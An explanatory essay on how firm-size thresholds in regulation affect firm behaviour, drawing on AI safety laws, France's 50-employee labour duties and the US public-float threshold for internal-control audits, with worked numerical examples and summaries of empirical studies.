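# Firm-size thresholds in regulation and the exemption of smaller AI developers

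## How a size threshold can change what a firm does

A size threshold is a level of staff, revenue, assets, market value or computing power above which a legal duty applies to a firm. Labour, securities, tax and banking laws all use such thresholds, and legislators have recently included them in laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). California, New York and Illinois impose the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable AI models only if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and impose lesser duties or none on smaller developers.

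A California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold (then $100 million) to SB 53, the bill that became the state's AI safety law, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Critics reply that a threshold that protects small firms can also keep them small. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, reports that some observers worry companies will keep their computing just below the law's limit or arrange their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* adds that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they put different costs on firms engaged in the same activity. If the critics are right, the damage would fall on the firms the legislators wanted to help, the smaller developers trying to compete with the market leaders. Because the AI thresholds are new, most of the measured evidence on this question comes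 from older thresholds.

Besides revenue, AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, that fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. Training compute is a loose proxy for things that are harder to measure, such as what a model can do and how badly someone could misuse it. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and the measure ignores how many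 people end up using the model. The report favours using it, if at all, as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

### Why lawmakers exempt small firms

The main argument is that part of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, meaning it does not depend on the firm's size. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, gives the example of a rule that makes employers file information on every new hire. The firm has to find out what the rule requires, design a form, train its staff and check that they use it, which costs roughly the same for five new hires as for five hundred.

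Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than twenty employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Such figures are somewhat suspect, because firms that report their own compliance costs have a reason to exaggerate, and many studies compare large firms under the full rule with small firms that are already exempt. Still, most of the research Bradford reviews also finds that regulation costs small firms proportionally more, and comparing them while they are exempt would tend to hide that disadvantage.

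The benefits of a rule grow with the number of workers it covers, while part of its cost is fixed. A minimum wage, for example, does more good at an employer with a thousand workers than at one with five. This difference can justify exempting small firms. Suppose a rule costs each firm €40,000 a year plus €500 per worker, and brings society €1,500 per worker. Each worker then adds €1,000 of net benefit, so a firm needs 40 workers to cover the fixed cost, and society is better off exempting firms with fewer.

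Brock and Evans (1985) gave the early formal version of this argument in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*. By tiering they mean lighter requirements on smaller firms. In their model the regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. When larger firms can comply at lower cost per unit of size, tiered rules can under some conditions leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Bradford reports that Brock and Evans also warned in the article that exemptions would encourage larger businesses to become inefficiently small to qualify, and critics of AI thresholds now repeat this warning.

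Another argument for exemptions, that small firms do less harm, is weaker. The legal scholar Richard Pierce has argued that small businesses commit a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption is still justified, because for a small enough firm the fixed cost outweighs any possible benefit. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold should be five employees or five hundred. Kaplow (2017) also points out, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, that exempt firms may do more harm because they are exempt, and because harmful business moves to them. In AI, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a very influential and potentially risky model.

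An exemption can also remove an incentive for small firms to merge when merging would be beneficial. Bradford imagines five small firms, each of which would pay 100 to comply with a rule that brings a benefit of 90 per firm. If the firms stay separate, exempting them is better than regulating them. But if a single firm of their combined size could comply for 350, with a benefit of 450, and merging would cost only 50, then regulating them and letting them merge is the better policy.

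### The arithmetic of stopping at 49

Economists call a size threshold a notch if the total cost of regulation jumps there, so that growing slightly can leave a firm worse off, and a kink if only the cost of each further unit of size changes. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) gives an example of a notch from American income tax. A credit for retirement savings gave a married couple earning $30,000 back half of their first $2,000 in deposits, but only a fifth if they earned $30,001, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. Congress put a similar notch into a credit for first-time home buyers in 2009. When it extended the credit a year later, it replaced the notch with kinks by phasing the credit out gradually as income rose.

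Suppose a country's labour duties begin at 50 employees, as many do in France. Suppose also that each extra worker adds €4,000 to a firm's yearly profit, until the firm reaches the size that suits its business, and that hiring the 50th worker triggers duties costing €40,000 a year.

| Size the firm would choose without the rule | Extra yearly profit compared with 49 | After paying for the duties |
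|---|---|---|
| 50 | €4,000 | −€36,000 |
| 54 | €20,000 | −€20,000 |
| 58 | €36,000 | −€4,000 |
| 59 | €40,000 | €0 |
| 60 | €44,000 | €4,000 |
| 70 | €84,000 | €44,000 |

A firm that would otherwise employ 50 to 58 people makes more profit by staying at 49. Employing 59 is exactly as profitable as employing 49, and a firm that would employ 60 or more does better to grow past the threshold and pay for the duties. Dividing the €40,000 cost of the duties by the €4,000 profit per worker shows that the firm needs ten extra hires to break even. If the cost doubled to €80,000, the affected range would widen to 50 to 68. If the profit per worker doubled instead, the range would shrink to 50 to 53. With a kink, such as a charge of €1,000 a year for each worker after the 49th, no firm in the example would stop at 49, because every further hire would still bring in €3,000.

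The constant gain of €4,000 per worker is a simplification. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses a model in which more able managers run bigger firms, and each additional worker in a firm contributes less than the one before. The last few hires are therefore worth little to the owner, who gives them up easily. If the gain per worker starts at €4,000 and falls towards zero, more firms stop at 49 workers than the table implies.

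A yearly cost can stop a firm from growing past the threshold, but a one-off cost mostly delays that growth. Suppose the €40,000 is a one-off cost of setting up a reporting system. A firm that wants 55 people gains €24,000 a year from the extra six, so it recovers the cost in under two years. If owners look five years ahead and ignore interest, the only firm that still does better by staying at 49 is one that would otherwise have stopped at 50.

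The speed of growth matters at least as much. Two firms with 49 employees might both face the yearly €40,000 cost and both have room to grow well beyond 60. The faster one hires 20 people at once and is €40,000 a year better off from the start. The slower one can add only one person a year. Compared with staying at 49, it loses €36,000 in the first year, €32,000 in the second, and €180,000 in total before the yearly losses end. It recovers that total only in the nineteenth year, when it has 68 employees. An owner with ordinary patience would stay at 49. Predicting how a threshold will affect AI challengers therefore requires knowing how fast they are growing when they reach it.

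A cliff effect is any change in firms' behaviour that a notch causes, such as slower growth, misreported size or restructuring. Kaplow shows that such a change is not always a loss to society, using a model in which even regulated production does some harm. If a regulated firm cuts its output from 100 units that each do 2 units of damage to 49 unregulated units that each do 3, total damage falls from 200 to 147. Where production is harmful enough, firms may have too little incentive to shrink below the threshold. The result depends on harm rising with output, so it is more relevant to a polluting factory than to a firm avoiding paperwork.

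### How researchers measure the response

If firms do stop growing at 49, there should be more of them just below the threshold than one would expect without it. Economists call this bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews the bunching method, which economists first developed to study taxes and have since begun to apply to regulation.

A researcher counts the firms at each size, fits a smooth curve to those outside a band around the threshold, and extends the curve across the band to estimate how many firms would be there without the rule. This method assumes that the threshold does not affect firms far from it and that the distribution would be smooth without it, as Dharmapala (2023) explains in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*. Where data from before the law are available, researchers can check the curve against the earlier distribution,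 as Dharmapala does.

Suppose the curve for the invented country implies 100 firms at each size from 49 to 58, but the researcher finds 1,000 firms at 49 and none from 50 to 58. The 900 extra firms at 49 match the 900 missing above it. Since firms gave up as many as nine workers to avoid the duties, but not ten, the duties must cost between nine and ten times the yearly profit from one worker. If that profit is €4,000, the duties cost €36,000 to €40,000 a year. If it is €8,000, the same distribution implies twice that cost. The researcher can therefore estimate the cost of the duties from the distribution only by also knowing or assuming how much profit a firm loses by staying small.

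Real distributions are never as clean as the simplest theory predicts. Garicano and colleagues describe a bulge that begins somewhat below the threshold and a valley above it instead of an empty gap. They attribute this to errors in measuring size and to the cost of adjusting it. Some notches have a range just above them that nobody should choose. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses the people who remain in that range to estimate how many have not noticed the rule or cannot easily respond. Slemrod recounts that Pakistani income tax records showed many wage earners in that range, while the self-employed responded more readily. A small bulge may therefore understate how people would respond if they had more time.

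Little bunching just below a threshold could mean that the duties are light or that the threshold is hard to avoid. Dharmapala studied rules that depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold in a company. Managers can reduce public float, but only at some cost that nobody observes. Some firms may even welcome a rule and gather just above the threshold, if the rule makes investors trust their accounts. Bunching therefore reflects the rule's burden minus any such benefit, as the firms themselves see it.

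A bulge also doesn't show what the firms in it have done. Some may have stopped hiring, while others may have left people off the count or moved them to a second company. Slemrod passes on an anecdote about property tax in Jerusalem, where in 2010 a flat of more than 120 square metres was taxed at a higher rate on its entire area. People reportedly bought two smaller flats side by side and knocked down the wall, leaving two small homes in the tax records. If the threshold is based on revenue, firms may also record a December sale in January. Slemrod has long argued that people change the timing of transactions most readily, their accounting next, and their real activity least. To tell these responses apart, researchers need a second source, such as payroll records to compare with the reported headcount, or ownership data that link sister companies.

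The most serious gap concerns firms far from the threshold. Garicano and colleagues allow for duties that carry a cost per worker as well as a fixed cost, and in their model the per-worker cost makes every firm above the threshold smaller, including those with thousands of employees. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the number of firms normally falls with size along a straight line, and a per-worker cost shifts the part of the line above the threshold downwards. Garicano and colleagues use this shift, along with the bulge and the valley, to estimate the cost of the duties. A researcher who fits one curve to the firms on both sides of the threshold and looks only for a bulge could mistake the lowered part for what the line would look like without the duties. Counting firms near 50 employees also can't reveal which owners never tried to build a company of 500 because they expected trouble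 at 50.

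## France: labour duties at 50 employees

French firms take on new obligations at several sizes, but the longest list begins at 50 employees. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *L’impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés*, describe the law as it stood before recent reforms. An employer who reached 50 had to:

- set up a works council, an elected staff committee, and meet it at least every two months
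- set up and train a health and safety committee
- accept a union representative if a union named one
- share part of the profits with staff
- prepare a formal plan before making large numbers of people redundant

The employer had to give the works council a room and a yearly budget of 0.2% of payroll, and to release its three elected members for 20 paid hours a month each, according to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. A single staff committee has since taken over the council's work.

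The number of French firms drops sharply at 50 employees. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), an evaluation for the French government, found that 1,213 firms reported 49 employees in tax returns for 2018 and only 537 reported 50. Garicano and colleagues find no similar cluster of American firms just below 50 employees.

### From a gap in the distribution to a 2.3% tax

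Garicano and colleagues built a model to turn this break into a cost. In the model, everyone can either work for a wage or run a firm, and people differ in managerial ability. A manager of ability α with n workers produces αn^θ. The exponent θ governs how fast each extra worker's contribution falls, and Garicano and colleagues put it at 0.8, a value from earlier research. Up to 49 workers, the manager pays each the wage w. From the 50th on, every worker costs slightly more than the wage, τw, and the firm may also owe a fixed amount F:

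- with 49 workers or fewer, profit = αn^0.8 − wn
- with 50 workers or more, profit = αn^0.8 − τwn − F

The least able people work for others, somewhat more able people run firms that stay below 50 employees, and the most able run larger firms and pay for the duties.

The duties also lower wages. They raise large firms' costs, so these firms hire fewer people and demand for labour falls. Firms with fewer than 50 employees then get cheaper labour without owing the duties, and some workers find it worthwhile to start their own firms.

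To estimate the costs, Garicano and colleagues fitted the model to 41,067 manufacturing firms with 10 to 1,000 employees in the year 2000. The valley above the threshold ends at about 59 employees. Beyond that, the number of firms again follows a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope as before the threshold but lower down. In the model, only a cost per worker can lower the line, because a purely fixed cost would produce only a bulge and a valley.

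The implied tax can be calculated from the size of this drop. In the model, the duties multiply the number of firms above the valley by τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)), where β, the steepness of the line, is about 1.8. With θ at 0.8, the exponent is −4. If there are about 9% fewer firms at each larger size than the line through the smaller firms predicts, the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour, because 1.023^−4 is about 0.91. The result is sensitive to θ. The same shortfall implies a tax of 1.7% with θ at 0.85 and 5.9% with θ at 0.5.

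The estimated fixed cost is, oddly, negative, at minus 94% of one worker's yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the records firms must keep for the government may also help them manage their staff. A firm with 50 employees pays 50 × 2.3% − 94%, or about a fifth of a yearly wage, which is less than €7,000. Each further worker adds 2.3% of a wage. The jump in cost at 50 employees is therefore small in their model, and most of the burden comes from the cost per worker at firms well above that size.

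### Who gains and who loses

The total loss depends heavily on how far wages can fall. Garicano and colleagues calculated it for two cases, one where wages fall freely and one where they fall only 70% as far.

| | Wages fall freely | Wages fall 70% as far |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, share of GDP | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Part of that loss due to lower output | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| Expected pay of workers | −1.8% | −3.9% |
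| Profits of existing firms below the threshold | +7.2% | +5.0% |
| Profits of firms that stop at 49 | +6.1% | +3.9% |
| Profits of firms above the threshold | −1.2% | −3.3% |

Small firms gain from lower wages. Even firms that stop growing at 49 employees gain on average, because they save more on wages than they lose by staying small. Workers, whom the duties are meant to benefit, lose the most.

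When wages can fall freely, output hardly changes, and nearly all of the 1.3% is the cost of the duties. Garicano and colleagues count that cost as waste. They argue that workers who valued the duties would accept lower pay at firms with just over 50 employees, and pay doesn't dip there. But some of the money reaches workers. Askenazy and colleagues find that the wage bill per employee jumps when firms report 50 employees, largely because of profit sharing. That money is a transfer from owners to staff, so it makes little sense to count it as a loss to the economy.

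The higher total of 3.4% comes mainly from unemployment. Garicano and colleagues chose the 70% figure so that the duties at 50 employees would create 2.6 percentage points of unemployment, the entire gap between the French and American structural rates in the mid-2000s. One group of rules is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also tried setting wage flexibility using research into the minimum wage and a Finance Ministry model, which gave losses of 3.7% and 4.0% respectively. The conclusion that rigid wages increase the losses from the duties is therefore more secure than any particular total.

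Some discussions of the French threshold cite a loss of about 5% of GDP, a figure from a 2013 working paper by Garicano and colleagues. They estimated the tax at 1.3% and the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages are flexible, or 5.1% if wages cannot fall at all. In their 2016 article they estimated a higher tax, which raises the loss in both cases, but they let wages fall most of the way in the second case, which lowers the upper figure to 3.4%. They also replaced data for 2002 to 2007 with data for 2000, but this explains only part of the change in the tax, because the newer method gives between 1.7% and 2.3% whichever years they use.

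### A one-off cost instead

In *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) explain the same break in the firm-size distribution with a different kind of cost. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it reaches 50 employees, and then a payroll tax for as long as it stays above that threshold. The values that best reproduce the break are a one-off cost of about one year's salary for an average employee and a payroll tax of only 0.04%. They estimate that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by roughly a tenth of that if new firms could enter easily.

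The two teams differ mostly over firms far above the threshold. Gourio and Roys fit the break around 50, whereas Garicano and colleagues also attribute the shortage of firms at every larger size to the duties. If anything else makes French firms above 50 scarcer, their 2.3% estimate is too high. But Garicano and colleagues have a good argument against a purely one-off cost. Firms that had 50 employees at some point in the past five years should already have paid it and have no reason to avoid crossing again, yet they also cluster at 49.

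Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier made a third estimate covering the thresholds at 10, 20 and 50 together. They used the source with the sharpest breaks to find an upper limit. They calculate that without the thresholds, the share of firms with fewer than 10 employees would fall by 0.4 percentage points and the share with 20 to 250 would rise by 0.2 points.

### Firms that only look small

All these estimates rely mainly on the headcounts that firms report on their tax returns. France also has payroll records, for which employers must file a declaration on each employee. Employers can't easily leave people out, because the social security system uses these declarations to calculate pensions and other benefits, and certified payroll software produces them.

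Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier compared the two sources for 2005. In the tax returns, 2.4 times as many firms had 49 employees as had 50, while in the payroll records the ratio was 1.2. A smooth distribution with the slope that Garicano and colleagues estimate would give about 1.04, so most of the bunching disappears in the payroll records, but perhaps not all of it. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier suspected that some firms were under-reporting their headcount to the tax office, but couldn't see why they would, because the office doesn't use headcount to calculate tax.

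On their tax returns, firms report the average of their headcounts on the last day of each quarter. Askenazy and colleagues calculated the same average from payroll records for 2002 to 2015, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared. They then compared the two figures for each firm. Small errors were common at every size, and even far from the threshold about half of firms reported too few employees. That share rose to about 70% as firms reached 50.

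The pattern of the errors is more informative. Reports that are too low by one person become much more common at a true size of 50, reports too low by two at 51, and reports too low by three at 52. Each of these errors brings the reported number down to 49. Askenazy and colleagues still found such peaks among firms with more than 70 employees. They also considered whether firms really do cluster at 49 employees and inaccurate payroll records blur the cluster. In that case, the payroll records would show some of these firms with 48 employees, and reports too high by one would peak at that size. They found no such peak.

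Firms benefit from reporting 49 employees because the number on the tax return determines in practice whether they set up a works council. The share of firms with a council, or at least a filed election report, jumps from about 25% to 60% when the reported number reaches 50. It doesn't jump when the true full-time-equivalent number, which the law uses, reaches 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time-equivalent staff had filed no election report. Profit sharing follows the same pattern.

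Outsiders can rarely correct the headcount a firm reports. The legal headcount weights part-time and temporary staff by the hours they work, and until 2016 neither employees nor unions could see the data needed to calculate it, though they could see the headcount from the tax return, which the commercial courts publish. Askenazy and colleagues read thousands of pages of labour inspectorate reports and found no sign that inspectors check firm size. In a brief on this research, the policy institute IPP (2022) concludes that firms which fear the duties have every reason to misreport.

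One court case shows how hard the rules are to enforce. A firm didn't set up profit sharing in 2005, claiming it had fewer than 50 employees. Workers sued in 2009. The works council's auditor counted 50.31 staff in November 2004, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures only in 2017.

Firms that misreport their size declare every worker to social security but write a lower total on a form that nobody checks. Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting matters much, citing heavy fines, possible prison sentences and 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. They also argue that workers are harder to hide than revenue, but this kind of misreporting doesn't require hiding workers.

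Garicano and colleagues also show that investment per worker rises just below 50, as it would if firms bought machines instead of hiring. Misreporting could produce the same pattern, because a firm with 52 workers that reports 49 has higher investment per reported worker without investing more. Hours per employee also rise, by 3.6%, which may be real overtime.

Their better defence is that the 2.3% estimate depends mostly on the shortage of larger firms and much less on the peak at 49 employees. They report similar estimates from payroll data. So the misreporting evidence undermines the idea that thousands of firms have stopped growing at 49, but it doesn't refute the estimated cost per worker at larger firms.

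### Do firms near the threshold really grow more slowly?

Tax returns suggest that some firms stop growing at 49 employees. Garicano and colleagues found that 12% of firms with 49 employees reported the same number a year later, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Askenazy and colleagues found the same pattern in reported numbers, but when they measured growth from payroll records, firms that had reported 49 employees grew as fast as those that had reported 50 or more.

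They also followed firms whose true headcount was between 50 and 54. Some reported fewer than 50 employees, while others reported accurately or nearly so. The under-reporting firms had been growing faster beforehand, but afterwards the two groups grew at about the same rate. Ten years later, the under-reporting firms were almost as likely as the others to report 50 or more employees. Misreporting therefore seems to let firms put off the duties for some years while they continue to grow. Because the two groups had different histories, this comparison can't prove that the duties leave growth unaffected.

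The duties cost firms money. Firms that reported 40 to 49 employees earned about €6,400 a year in profit per employee, against €5,300 for firms that reported more. For a firm of 50, that is a difference of €55,000. Askenazy and colleagues attribute most of this to works councils and profit sharing, but they seem to have made an error. They put the council's yearly budget, which is 0.2% of payroll, at €29,000, but for 50 people earning about €29,000 each it would be €2,900. With the corrected figure, and allowing for the many firms that don't comply, the two duties account for about €30,000 of the €55,000.

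Even €30,000 is several times the cost at 50 employees that Garicano and colleagues infer from the shape of the firm-size distribution. A jump in cost that large should stop many firms from growing if they have no other way to avoid it. Easy misreporting would explain why so few stop. It also makes the French experience a poor guide to a threshold where firms can't misreport their size, because more of them might choose to stay small.

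The most recent evidence is consistent with a small effect. Mikayelyan and colleagues also found no marked cluster of firms just below 50 employees in payroll data for 2015 or 2022. On logarithmic scales, though, they found slightly more firms with 30 to 50 employees than expected, and these firms grow slightly more slowly than others. Some owners may start limiting growth well before the threshold, but the researchers acknowledge that other causes could produce the same small excess. They looked for signs that firms were setting up subsidiaries, buying machines or using trainees to avoid hiring, and found none.

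Their method can't settle the argument over larger firms. They fit a single line to firms on both sides of the threshold, those with 12 to 30 and 70 to 150 full-time-equivalent employees, so they could miss a cost per worker that makes all larger firms scarcer.

Italy imposes stricter dismissal rules on firms with more than 15 employees. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier report that researchers there found a statistically significant but small effect on firm size.

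### Fewer small inventions

The duties could also discourage innovation, because a successful new product usually requires more staff. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used patent data to show that the share of innovating French firms dips just below 50 employees. They also found that firms normally patent more when demand grows in their export markets, but that those just below the threshold respond much less. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate that the duties lower innovation in the whole economy by about 5%.

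The study found the loss in incremental patents and no comparable effect on radical ones. This makes sense if owners are weighing the cost of the duties. For a firm just under 50 employees, a minor improvement might bring in enough business to hire three more people, which would trigger the duties without covering their cost. A breakthrough could take the firm far past 50, with enough new business to cover it. Garicano and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2016.

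Misreporting probably doesn't explain the dip, although Askenazy and colleagues note that an earlier version of the innovation study took firm size only from tax returns. Misreporting would put some larger firms among those reporting 49 employees, and larger firms generally patent more, so it would tend to hide a dip. Of the evidence that the French threshold changes what firms actually do, the dip seems the hardest to dismiss as a reporting error.

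### Five years in a row

French lawmakers have tried several times to soften the threshold effects. A 2008 law spread some of the costs over time for firms that crossed a threshold between 2008 and 2010. For example, a firm that reached 20 employees had six years instead of three to move up to the full training levy. The duties at 50 employees also depended on a firm's recent headcount. By 2015, a firm had to set up a works council only if it had employed at least 50 people for 12 months within the previous three years.

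The PACTE law of May 2019 went much further, and its supporters cited the high estimates by Garicano and colleagues. From January 2020, as Mikayelyan and colleagues explain, a firm counts as crossing a threshold only after being at or above it for five consecutive years. One full calendar year below the threshold ends the duties, and they return only after another five consecutive years at or above it.

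Suppose a firm grows past 50 employees, has a bad year, and recovers.

| Year | Employees | Consecutive years at 50 or more | Does the firm owe the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 54 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 55 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 48 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 53 | 1 | No |
| 6 to 8 | 54 to 58 | 2 to 4 | No |
| 9 | 60 | 5 | No |
| 10 | 61 | 6 | Yes |

Without the bad year, the duties would have begun in year 6. One year at 48 postpones them until year 10.

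The delay helps slow-growing firms the most. If its duties begin at once, the hypothetical firm that adds one worker a year falls €180,000 behind a firm that stays at 49. With the five-year rule, it is €60,000 ahead by the end of year 5, when it has 54 employees. It loses a total of €40,000 over the next four years, which still leaves it €20,000 ahead. It breaks even for the year in year 10 and gains every year after that.

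But the owner could postpone the duties from year 6 to year 11 by cutting back to 49 employees for year 5. A firm that dipped below 50 every fifth year would never owe them. The rule makes it cheaper to grow past 50, but it also gives firms a strong reason to dip below 50 briefly. A firm that can misreport its size could get the same delay without dismissing anyone.

The relief is also partial. The rules on works councils and union representatives still use the labour code's own headcount, not the new rule. PACTE also moved several duties from 20 employees to 50, including written workplace rules and a contribution to a national housing fund. This benefited firms with 20 to 49 employees but increased the number of duties that start at 50.

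So far there is little sign that the law has changed how firms grow. Mikayelyan and colleagues compared the number of firms reporting 50 or 51 employees on their tax returns with the number reporting 48 or 49. The ratio rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.45 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2022. A smooth distribution would give about 0.93. The bunching below 50 in tax returns is therefore shrinking, but this began before the law took effect. The researchers suggest that owners may worry less about crossing 50 now that the duties come later, or may report more accurately because the social security agencies have sent each firm an official headcount since 2018.

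In the payroll records, the slight excess of firms with 30 to 50 employees was the same after the law as before. But the data end in 2022, and a firm that reached 50 employees in 2020 would not owe the delayed duties until 2025, so the data can't show whether firms cut staff near the end of the five-year delay.

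## United States: internal-control audits at $75 million of public float

In the United States, whether a listed company must pay an auditor to examine its internal controls depends partly on a threshold for public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies can stay below this threshold partly by changing how they raise money, whereas French firms can stay below theirs by hiring less or misreporting their headcount.

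Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve payments and another record them. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on whether the controls work, which is known as attestation. Most of the dispute over Section 404 has been about attestation, because it is generally thought to be the more expensive part.

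The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that larger companies spend more on complying with the Act, but that the burden is heavier for smaller ones. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found the same pattern in the cost of the internal-control audit. In survey results cited by Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, the median company with a float between $75 million and $250 million put the cost of Section 404 at $510,000, including $150,000 in audit fees for attestation. How the cost varies with size is probably more reliable than these self-reported totals. In the survey data, a company with ten times the float spends only about 2.9 times as much.

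### How a delay became an exemption

The Act didn't exempt small companies from Section 404. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, had introduced a $75 million threshold in September 2002 to give smaller companies more time to file their annual and quarterly reports. In May 2003 it used the same threshold to give them a later start on Section 404. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) documents how the SEC then repeatedly postponed that start.

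| SEC decision or proposal | Small companies must comply for fiscal years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| May 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| August 2006 | 15 December 2007 (management's report), 15 December 2008 (attestation) |

Companies above the threshold began to comply in late 2004. According to Accounting Today, Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told a House committee that smaller companies needed no further delay. Those companies began publishing management's own report on internal controls in 2007, but the SEC postponed auditor attestation again in 2008 and 2009, and Congress made the exemption permanent in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

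Share prices of companies below the threshold rose when the SEC announced extensions to the compliance deadline, which suggests that investors valued the delay and perhaps hoped for a full exemption. A company that stayed below $75 million in 2004 therefore gained a year or two of lower costs and kept its chance of never having to comply.

Crossing the threshold was also hard to undo. At first, a company that reached $75 million could leave the stricter regime only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years. From December 2005, its float had to fall below $50 million. A brief rise in the share price when float was measured could therefore subject a company to years of audits.

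Dodd-Frank also told the SEC to study whether companies with a float of up to $250 million needed relief. In 2011 its staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011). The SEC nevertheless extended the exemption in 2020 by adding a revenue test. Companies with a float between $75 million and $700 million no longer need attestation if their yearly revenue is below $100 million (Center for Audit Quality, *SEC Amendment to Accelerated Filer Definition*, 2020). A separate relief for newly listed companies ends after five years, and the SEC wanted companies past that point to stay exempt while they built up their business. In 2026 it proposed to redraw the categories again.

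For many companies, the 2020 change replaced the notch at $75 million of public float with one at $100 million of revenue. Gao and colleagues studied companies just above the old threshold. Their median sales were $79.5 million, so more than half would have passed the new revenue test.

### Ways to hold down public float

Under the SEC's rules, a company measures its public float on one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. It can reduce its float by lowering its share price or the number of shares outsiders hold, without cutting staff or turning away customers. It can buy back shares, pay dividends, or borrow instead of selling new shares. It can also publish bad news shortly before the measurement date.

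Companies also have some discretion over who counts as an outsider. Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $10. Its directors own 2 million of them, and an investment fund owns 700,000, or 7%. Companies usually treat holders of 10% or more as insiders, in which case the fund is an outsider and the float is $80 million. But some draw the line at 5%. If this company does that, the fund becomes an insider, the float falls to $73 million, and the company avoids the audit. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study in which Gao found that companies facing higher expected costs from Section 404 classed more of their shares as held by insiders.

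Gao and colleagues looked for these responses in the first years of the exemption. They compared 806 companies below the threshold with 485 that were already subject to the stricter rules. No company in either group had a total market value above $150 million. Companies in the second group had little reason to manage their float, because leaving the stricter regime was so difficult. The researchers measured how the gap between the groups changed from 1999–2001, before the Act, to June 2003–December 2005.

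Relative to the other group, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million were most at risk of crossing that threshold. Compared with smaller exempt companies, they cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets and the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

Exempt companies also became more likely to pay a dividend or buy back shares, which only 9.8% of companies in the whole sample did in a given year. The likelihood rose by 1.9 percentage points at the smaller exempt companies, relative to companies above the threshold, and by a further 3.2 points at the larger exempt companies. There is no obvious reason why Congress's 2003 cut in the dividend tax would have affected companies below $75 million more than those above it.

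Companies seem to have timed some responses to the test date. Exempt companies were less likely to report year-over-year earnings growth in the second fiscal quarter, and their earnings then rose unusually strongly in the third. The share of bad news in their press releases also rose by about 29 percentage points relative to the other group, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 175 company-quarters.

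The comparison between larger and smaller exempt companies is the most convincing part of the study. Companies above the threshold were paying to comply with Section 404 for the first time in 2004 and 2005, which could have changed their investment and payouts. Neither group of exempt companies had that expense, yet those closer to $75 million invested less than the smaller ones.

Ewens and colleagues, by contrast, found no cut in investment when they compared companies just above and just below several float thresholds, in years with and without the rules. Companies just below had more debt, paid out more cash and released more bad news in the second quarter, but insiders didn't own a larger share. This comparison may miss companies that began to hold back well before the threshold, the group in which Gao and colleagues found the cut. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*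 (Dharmapala 2016) offers some preliminary support for both sides, since companies that repeatedly reported a float just under $75 million had more debt and invested less.

The shift to debt is better established. David Weber and Yanhua Sunny Yang studied how small companies raised outside money before and after the Act, and they summarise the results in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. About 47% of the companies in their sample issued common stock and the rest issued debt. Exempt companies became 19.1 percentage points less likely to choose stock, relative to companies above the threshold. Exempt companies also used more leases and more preferred stock, a class of shares that doesn't count towards float.

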